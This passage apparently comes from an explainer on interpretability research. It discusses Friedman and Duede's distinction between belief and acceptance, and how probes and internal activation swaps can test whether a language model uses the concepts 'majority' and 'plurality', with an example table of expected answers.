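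Friedman and Duede make a related argument about beliefs. People sometimes accept a statement for practical purposes without believing it, as an engineer might assume that a bridge will carry its maximum load every day. Belief and acceptance can both guide action and fit with a person's other attitudes, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake one for the other. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should vary with the evidence. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study both a model's behaviour across many contexts and what happens inside it.

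Their objection is strongest against probes. A swap already includes a behavioural test, since researchers judge it by the model's answers. But one changed answer is weak evidence about a concept, just as one correct answer is. A tester could be more thorough by asking the questions about elections in Fenwick in three ways: as written, with "a plurality" in place of "a majority" in the prompt, and as written but with "majority" swapped for "plurality" inside the model. The table shows the answers to expect from a model that uses both words correctly.

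| Question | As written | With "plurality" in the prompt or swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| What are the staff costs after a 40/35/25 vote? | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| What is the most the sponsor could give the library? | $898 | $1,198 |
| What is the most the donor could give if 52% chose someone else? | $0 | $5,000 |

A model that already used "majority" to mean the largest share would give the answers in the last column from the start, and the swap should make little difference. If changing the prompt changed all three answers but the swap changed only the staff costs, the tester would have evidence that the model uses the swapped representation to judge whether a candidate has a majority, but not to work out what a majority implies or rules out.
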